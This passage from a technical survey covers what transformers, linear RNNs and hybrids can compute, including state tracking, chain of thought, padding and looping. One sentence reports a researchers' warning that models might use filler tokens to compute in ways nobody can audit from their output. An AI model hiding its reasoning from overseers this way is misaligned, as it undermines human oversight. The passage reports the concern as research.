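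Merrill and colleagues compared the architectures on three groups of 60 elements each: A5 (the even reorderings of five objects, which is not solvable), a solvable group in which order matters, and addition modulo 60. They measured how many layers each architecture needed to get at least 90% of sequences right. One layer of IDS4 or an ordinary RNN was enough for all three groups at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 sequences got longer, as the theory predicts.

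But they also needed more layers for the solvable group, which TC0 circuits can handle. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that the theorem explains the failures. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has since shown that log-precision transformers with saturated attention can solve every solvable word problem. Transformers' failure on the solvable group is therefore more likely to come from training than from a limit on what they can compute.

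### Negative eigenvalues

Practical linear RNNs use restricted matrices that hardware can multiply quickly. DeltaNet, for instance, uses $I - \beta kk^\top$, where the unit vector $k$ and the number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, depend on the token. This matrix multiplies the state's component along $k$ by $1-\beta$, erasing some or all of it, and leaves perpendicular components unchanged. Its eigenvalues are therefore $1-\beta$ and 1, which are never negative.

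Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this prevents a finite-precision linear RNN from computing parity at every length. Multiplying repeatedly by a positive number can shrink or grow a state but cannot make it alternate. Their remedy was to replace $\beta$ with $2\beta$, so that the second eigenvalue can go down to −1. With $\beta = 1$ and $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the matrix becomes

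$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is exactly a swap. On parity, with training sequences of up to 40 symbols and test sequences of up to 256, the change took both DeltaNet and Mamba from roughly chance to a perfect score in the best of three runs. One layer of the modified DeltaNet also learned S5 when every input was a single swap or no change.

Ordinary S5 remained hard, and every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. Reordering five objects can take four swaps, but DeltaNet can make only one per token in each layer. Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of several such matrices can handle any regular language, though each extra matrix requires more computation. They also trained the modified DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. Training was stable, and the model did about as well as the original on general benchmarks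 and predicted code and mathematics better.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. They designed RWKV-7, a linear RNN, released it in sizes up to 2.9 billion parameters, and proved that a constant number of its layers can recognize any regular language. On the 2024 group test, RWKV-7 needed fewer layers than transformers, S4 or Mamba, though slightly more than an ordinary RNN. Merrill is a co-author, but he only discussed, proofread and revised the appendix on expressivity, which Johan Wind and Tianyi Wu wrote.

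The released RWKV-7 models allow only part of the negative range, because Peng and colleagues saw unstable training when they allowed more. One of their proofs shows that the architecture can go beyond TC0, but it uses a setting outside that range, so it doesn't directly apply to the released models.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) applies the same idea to transformers. Many large models use the position encoding RoPE, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends only on the distance between two tokens. PaTH instead multiplies together DeltaNet-like matrices, one for each token between the two, with eigenvalues that can approach −1. A single layer with two attention heads can then solve an NC1-complete problem. The proof is adapted from the one for RWKV-7. This result doesn't contradict the TC0 bound, because the proof of that bound assumes that an attention score depends only on the two positions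 involved. In tests of models with 760 million parameters, PaTH also modelled language better than RoPE.

### The price in parallelism

These architectures exceed TC0 but still train in parallel, which is relevant to Merrill and Sabharwal's parallelism tradeoff. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the extra power reduces parallelism. They measured parallelism by the depth of a circuit with two-input gates, which are closer to real hardware than TC0's gates with unlimited inputs. The table gives their results. Its last column assumes the usual conjectures about complexity classes.

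| Architecture | Complexity class | Circuit depth for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | Within TC0 | $\log n$ |
| Linear RNN with permutation-diagonal matrices | NC1-complete | $\log n$ |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete | $\log n \cdot \log^* n$ |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | L-complete | About $\log^2 n$ |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | P-complete | More than any power of $\log n$ |

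PNC1 contains the problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve when their gates add, subtract and multiply numbers and a positive output means yes. The function $\log^* n$ grows extremely slowly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the resulting slowdown is a factor of 3 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, compared with 16 to 20 for a nonlinear RNN with log precision.

They also trained networks on problems from the higher classes. Only nonlinear RNNs did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, which is L-complete. Nonlinear RNNs and linear ones of the DeltaNet type learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not. The tradeoff is therefore milder but still exists, since an architecture can gain state tracking by giving up a little parallelism but must give up far more to go much beyond that.

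### Olmo Hybrid

Linear RNNs have a fixed-size state, so they struggle to copy or recall details from a long text, which attention does well. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined linear RNN and attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters. They started from Ai2's transformer Olmo 3, replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a DeltaNet whose state can also decay, and allowed negative eigenvalues. They proved that such a hybrid can solve some formal problems, related to running code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

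The hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. After a second stage of training on selected data, it outscored Olmo 3 in all five areas of Ai2's main evaluation. On a harder version of MMLU, it scored 43.1%, compared with 36.6% for Olmo 3.

The largest gain was on RULER, a test of long inputs. At 64,000 tokens the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gap came from using a different method to extend the hybrid to long texts. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. The comparison is unusually well controlled for models of this size, but Merrill and colleagues also changed the data and batch size in the second stage of training.

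These results don't establish that state tracking caused the improvement. The theory would most naturally predict a benefit on code, yet the hybrid trailed there after the first stage, 17.1 to 19.6, and led only narrowly after the second. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious why solving particular formal problems should help with an exam like MMLU. They argue formally that a more expressive architecture can make better use of data and computing power, even on tasks unrelated to the additional problems it can solve. Their smaller, fully controlled experiments confirm that hybrids scale better, but replacing attention with recurrence changes more than expressivity, so the gain may have another cause.

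Other developers have adopted hybrids, but Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use versions of the architecture without negative eigenvalues.

### StateBench

By 2026, S5 had become the usual test of state tracking, although few everyday tasks involve arbitrary reordering. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal therefore introduced StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* derives the levels from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem and illustrates each with a line of code.

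| Level | What an update can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | `let x = 4` |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a variable with a new value | `var x = 4` |
| Solvable | Change a variable using its own value | `x = x + 5` |
| General | Copy or swap variables | `x = y` |

Petty and his co-authors trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet handled the first three levels perfectly at every length. At the general level it learned the training lengths, and with negative eigenvalues it kept working up to about ten times those lengths. Hybrids behaved much like Gated DeltaNet. Transformers did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths, and they failed on long sequences even at the easiest level. S5 is therefore not needed to separate these architectures. In theory, both transformers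 and Gated DeltaNet can express a solution at the easiest level, so the gap there comes from what they learn.

Gated DeltaNet's success at the solvable level also came without negative eigenvalues, which seems to conflict with the parity theorem of Grazzi and colleagues. The explanation is that their proof assumes exact multiplication. Petty and his co-authors, with help from Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, found a counterexample that depends on rounding. It applies this matrix repeatedly:

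$$A = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

With exact arithmetic, the state stops changing after one step. But if the computer rounds every product to the nearest 1/25, the state $(9, 8)/25$ becomes $(10, 7)/25$, and the next step changes it back. The rounding errors make the state alternate, which is enough to tell odd from even. The example proves that this is possible, but not that trained networks do it.

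Pretrained models did much worse than those trained on the task. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, both with 7 billion parameters, did well at the easiest level and reached about 90% at the aperiodic one. At the general level, no pretrained model scored better than chance at any length. Olmo Hybrid's architecture can express a solution, but ordinary training had not led it to one. Models also did better when the updates were worded to resemble a RULER test than when the same updates described spreadsheet cells.

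The team also tested four commercial models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All did well at the two easier levels, but at the solvable and general levels their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper calls them reasoning models but doesn't specify how long they could reason or whether they could use tools. Both details matter because the TC0 bound doesn't apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, and a model with a code interpreter could run the updates in code. The scores therefore show a practical weakness in one setting but can't confirm a limit of the architecture.

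### How models track state

To see whether the harder levels matter for real programs, Petty and his co-authors measured sensitivity, which is how often changing a variable partway through a program could alter its final output. Sensitivity was low for the two easier levels of StateBench and high for the two harder ones. Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, clustered at both extremes. Some real code therefore resembles the harder levels in this respect, though high sensitivity alone doesn't mean that a program contains anything like S5. It remains unknown how common such problems are outside code.

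Other research looks inside models that have learned the task. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that models trained on permutations learn one of two mechanisms. In one, successive layers combine neighbouring groups of updates, much like the logarithmic shortcut that Liu and colleagues described. In the other, early layers determine whether the overall reordering is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers, and later layers combine updates to find the rest. Models with the first mechanism tended to learn faster and generalize better. Architecture and earlier training influenced which mechanism a model learned.

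Neither mechanism updates a single state token by token, as a person moving the cups would. Combining groups layer by layer also fits the theory, since a fixed number of layers can handle only a limited number of updates. But these models were trained specifically on permutations, and the experiments don't show whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow events in ordinary text.

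## What extra computation steps add

A model can track a state token by token if it writes the state down. To follow the five cups, it can write their order after each swap, then read that order back and apply the next swap. These written steps are a chain of thought, and the TC0 bound doesn't cover models that use one. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths. They also studied two ways to add computation without writing out steps. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, and looping applies the same layers repeatedly.

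### Early results on chains of thought

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, attributed the gain to greater "effective depth". A single pass performs only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. When the model takes its own output as input, each pass builds on the last, so the depth of the computation grows with the chain. They proved that a five-layer transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions by simplifying one operation at a time, and that its size need not grow with the expression. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the set of numbers finite. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer that answers without a chain would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. In their experiments, models without a chain mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on worked solutions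 learned the tasks and generalized to longer inputs.

Pérez and colleagues, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), had already proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Their proof assumed a non-standard form of attention and no layer normalization. It also gave each token its position as an unbounded number, which a transformer with layer normalization cannot represent. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), removed these assumptions and adapted the idea to the decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models.

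### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed rule determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token of the chain records one step. The chain never contains a copy of the tape, so the transformer has to compute the head's position and the symbol there from these records.

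| Step | Head position | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | b | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | c | −1 |
| 4 | ? | ? | ? |

For step 4, the transformer first combines the earlier moves (+1 +1 −1 = 1) to find that the head is at position 1. It then attends to the latest earlier step at position 1, which is step 2, and finds the symbol b. The rule is a finite table, so a feedforward layer can look up what to write in the next token. If the machine has not written anything at a position, the symbol there is blank. The original input has its own tape, which the transformer reads by attending to the input token at the corresponding position.

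One difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. After $i$ tokens, the head position $h$ comes out as $h/i$, so the same place on the tape looks different at different points in the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with what they call the layer-norm hash:

$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\;y,\;-x,\;-y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}, \qquad \phi\!\left(\tfrac{h}{i},\tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \phi(h,1)$$

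Position 1 may appear as 1/2 at one token and 1/4 at another, but both give the vector $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$ after rescaling by layer normalization, which obstructed the earlier construction. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 only if the positions are equal, so attention can find the matching position.

The proof assumes a transformer that uses saturated attention, lets each token attend only to earlier tokens and not to itself, and applies layer normalization to selected parts of a vector. Merrill and Sabharwal thank David Chiang for noticing that layer normalization in an earlier version of the paper did not match the standard design. They also stress that the proof doesn't show that training would find this construction.

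### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Since each token simulates one step, a transformer that writes a chain of $t$ tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in $t$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved upper limits on what the transformer can do. For an input of $n$ tokens, a computer can imitate the transformer by storing the chain and recomputing each new token, which takes memory proportional to $t + \log n$ and time close to $t^2 + n^2$. The table gives the consequences.

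| Length of chain | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, including the S5 word problem, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The context-sensitive languages are those that a nondeterministic machine can recognize with memory proportional to the input's length. To Merrill and Sabharwal's knowledge, the result in the last row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They added that running a large model a polynomial number of times would probably be impractical.

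For logarithmic chains, the 2023 paper proved only that transformers stay within L (logarithmic memory). *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved the tighter limit in the table. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten binary tokens before answering. There are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible chains, so a circuit can hold a copy of the model for every chain and check, all at once, whether each token is the one the model would have written. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. The copies make the circuit about a thousand times larger, but its depth is still constant, so the problem is in TC0. A chain of 1,000 binary tokens would have $2^{1000}$ possibilities, far too many to check this way.

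Li, Liu and their co-authors also proved a result for circuits that parallels the Turing machine simulation. With $T$ chain-of-thought steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can, by writing the value of one gate per token. Their transformers use a fixed number of bits for each number, which is more realistic than log precision. But they allow a different transformer for every input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use a single transformer for all lengths.

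A chain of worked steps might help a model by giving it more computation or by giving it more information during training. To separate these effects, Li, Liu and colleagues trained some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them reread those results. On S5, only the models that could reread their steps did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions.

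### Padding

Chain of thought is slow because the model has to finish one token before starting the next. Blank tokens are all fixed in advance, so the model can process them together. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a row of dots could replace a chain of thought. In one of their tasks, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit sequences and has to determine whether any three of them sum to zero modulo 10 in every position.

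A transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without them it did much worse, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items. The dots help because each one gives the model a position where it can add one pair of inputs. The next layer then looks for a third input that completes the sum.

Learning to use filler tokens was difficult for the models. They needed training examples that split the problem into independent pairwise sums. Ordinary chains of thought, in which later steps depend on earlier results, were not enough. Earlier tests had also found that filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues nevertheless warned that later models might perform computations that nobody could audit by reading their output. Such computations would still be limited to TC0, because adding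 polynomially many filler tokens lengthens the input without increasing the network's depth.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proved in 2025 that padded transformers can solve everything in TC0, which had been an open question. The proof uses the logic with majority quantifiers. On an input of $n$ tokens, a formula with $k$ variables has $n^k$ possible assignments of positions to variables, and each assignment gets its own blank token. For 100 tokens and two variables, that takes 10,000 blanks. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula at every blank in parallel. To evaluate "there exists a position $i$", a blank attends equally to all the blanks that assign the same positions to the other variables and checks whether the average is above zero.

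London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reached the same class for log precision in the same month. They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that padding extends what transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision can compute from a strict subset of AC0 to all of it. Their two-layer models learned parity with padding and apparently could not without it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) identifies numerical precision and depth as the main assumptions these results depend on.

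### Looping

Looping makes a computation deeper, rather than wider as padding does. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer can recognize any regular language if it repeats a block of eight layers about $\log_2 n$ times. Like Liu and colleagues, they combine neighbouring updates in pairs. The earlier construction needed different parameters for each input length, but theirs uses the same parameters for all lengths. Their main new technique lets a transformer divide small integers, which it does to determine whether each token still has a partial result to combine.

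For an input of 1,000 tokens, the direct chain-of-thought method writes about 1,000 tokens, each requiring a full run of the model, while looping needs ten repetitions. Doubling the input adds another 1,000 tokens to the chain but only one more loop. A chain of about ten tokens would not replace the loops, because a model whose chain length grows only logarithmically with the input stays within TC0.

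A looped model can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network, if it has enough blank tokens as padding. Each loop doubles the maximum length of the paths it can detect. The method uses one blank token for each triple of points $i$, $k$ and $j$. The token checks whether the model has already found paths from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$, and if so the model records a path from $i$ to $j$. Seven loops are enough for 100 points, but the method uses a million blank tokens.

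To test the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different sizes on the A5 word problem. Doubling the sequence length that a model could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four that their most efficient construction needs. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more tokens. The models had separate parameters in every layer, so the experiment supports the predictions about depth but doesn't show that looped models learn the same solution.

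*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that transformers with both polynomial padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops solve exactly the problems in $\text{TC}^d$, the class of circuits with majority gates and depth $(\log n)^d$. Together, the $\text{TC}^d$ classes make up NC, the class of problems that a parallel computer can solve quickly. Long chains of thought can solve every problem in P, which most theorists expect to be larger than NC. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares chains of thought with loops, which it treats as reasoning that stays in the model's internal vectors. It cites both of Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 papers.

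### How short a chain can be

The Turing machine simulation shows that a chain of a certain length is enough, but not that it is necessary. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a path in a network. The proof extends a 2020 argument about hard attention by Michael Hahn, who was also part of this group. They fix some of the input symbols so that every vector in the transformer depends on only a few of the rest. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more symbols for each of its tokens determines the whole chain and therefore the answer. This is impossible for parity, because many input symbols are still free and changing any one of them changes the answer.

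These bounds don't depend on any unproved conjecture, but they apply only when each attention head attends to a single position. Under the same assumption, the length of a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to compute parity. London and Kanade's models could learn parity with blank tokens because softmax attention can count.

In practice, transformers benefit from a chain on parity even though the problem is in TC0. Amiri and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 500 symbols, with chains that listed the parity so far. The models still succeeded when the chain kept only every third step, but not when it was much sparser. They argue that training rarely finds the one-pass solution because it is very sharp, and that a chain helps by making the solution much less sharp.

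Merrill's most recent work on the subject concerns how efficiently a chain of thought can carry out a textbook algorithm. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach a stored value, while a real computer can go straight to any address, so simulating an ordinary program of $t$ steps through a Turing machine can take about $t^2$ tokens. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid these extra tokens by having the chain record each change to memory as an address and a value. To read an address, the model attends to the latest entry for that address.

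A program of $t$ steps then needs about $t \log t$ tokens, or $t (\log t)^2$ if it uses multiplication or division. Ignoring constant factors, a program of a million steps needs about 20 million tokens instead of a trillion. The $t \log t$ figure is nearly the best possible, since a model needs about 20 binary tokens just to write down one 20-bit number. But none of the three constructions is a plain transformer of fixed size. One grows wider with the input, one passes vectors as well as tokens from step to step, and one adds a linear RNN layer, much as Olmo Hybrid does. It is still unknown whether a plain transformer can be this efficient.

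### What the single-pass bound means for reasoning models

The TC0 bound limits what a transformer can compute in one pass, though people sometimes read it as a limit on everything language models can work out. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 do not contradict the bound, because those systems could write long reasoning and reread it. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve any problem in P.

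A model may be able to solve a particular hard problem without writing out its reasoning, because the bound describes what happens as inputs grow and a single problem has a fixed size. By Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 formula, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough to recognize any given regular language on strings of length $n$. A transformer with 80 layers and suitable parameters could therefore do so on strings of about 260,000 symbols in one pass.

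*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies what trained models lose without their chains. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. It proves that a model cannot exceed this ceiling when its chain is replaced with text that does not depend on the chain's content. This strengthens the earlier results, which showed only that a model must fail on some inputs. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling for long random sequences from A5 is no better than guessing.

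Small transformers behaved as predicted. Those trained with a chain solved A5 at every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain solved short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Models with more layers reached longer sequences before this drop.

He and colleagues also erased open reasoning models' chains of thought on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models clearly relied on what they had written. But nobody knows how well a model could do on such problems without writing anything, so the drop doesn't prove that a different model would need a chain of thought.
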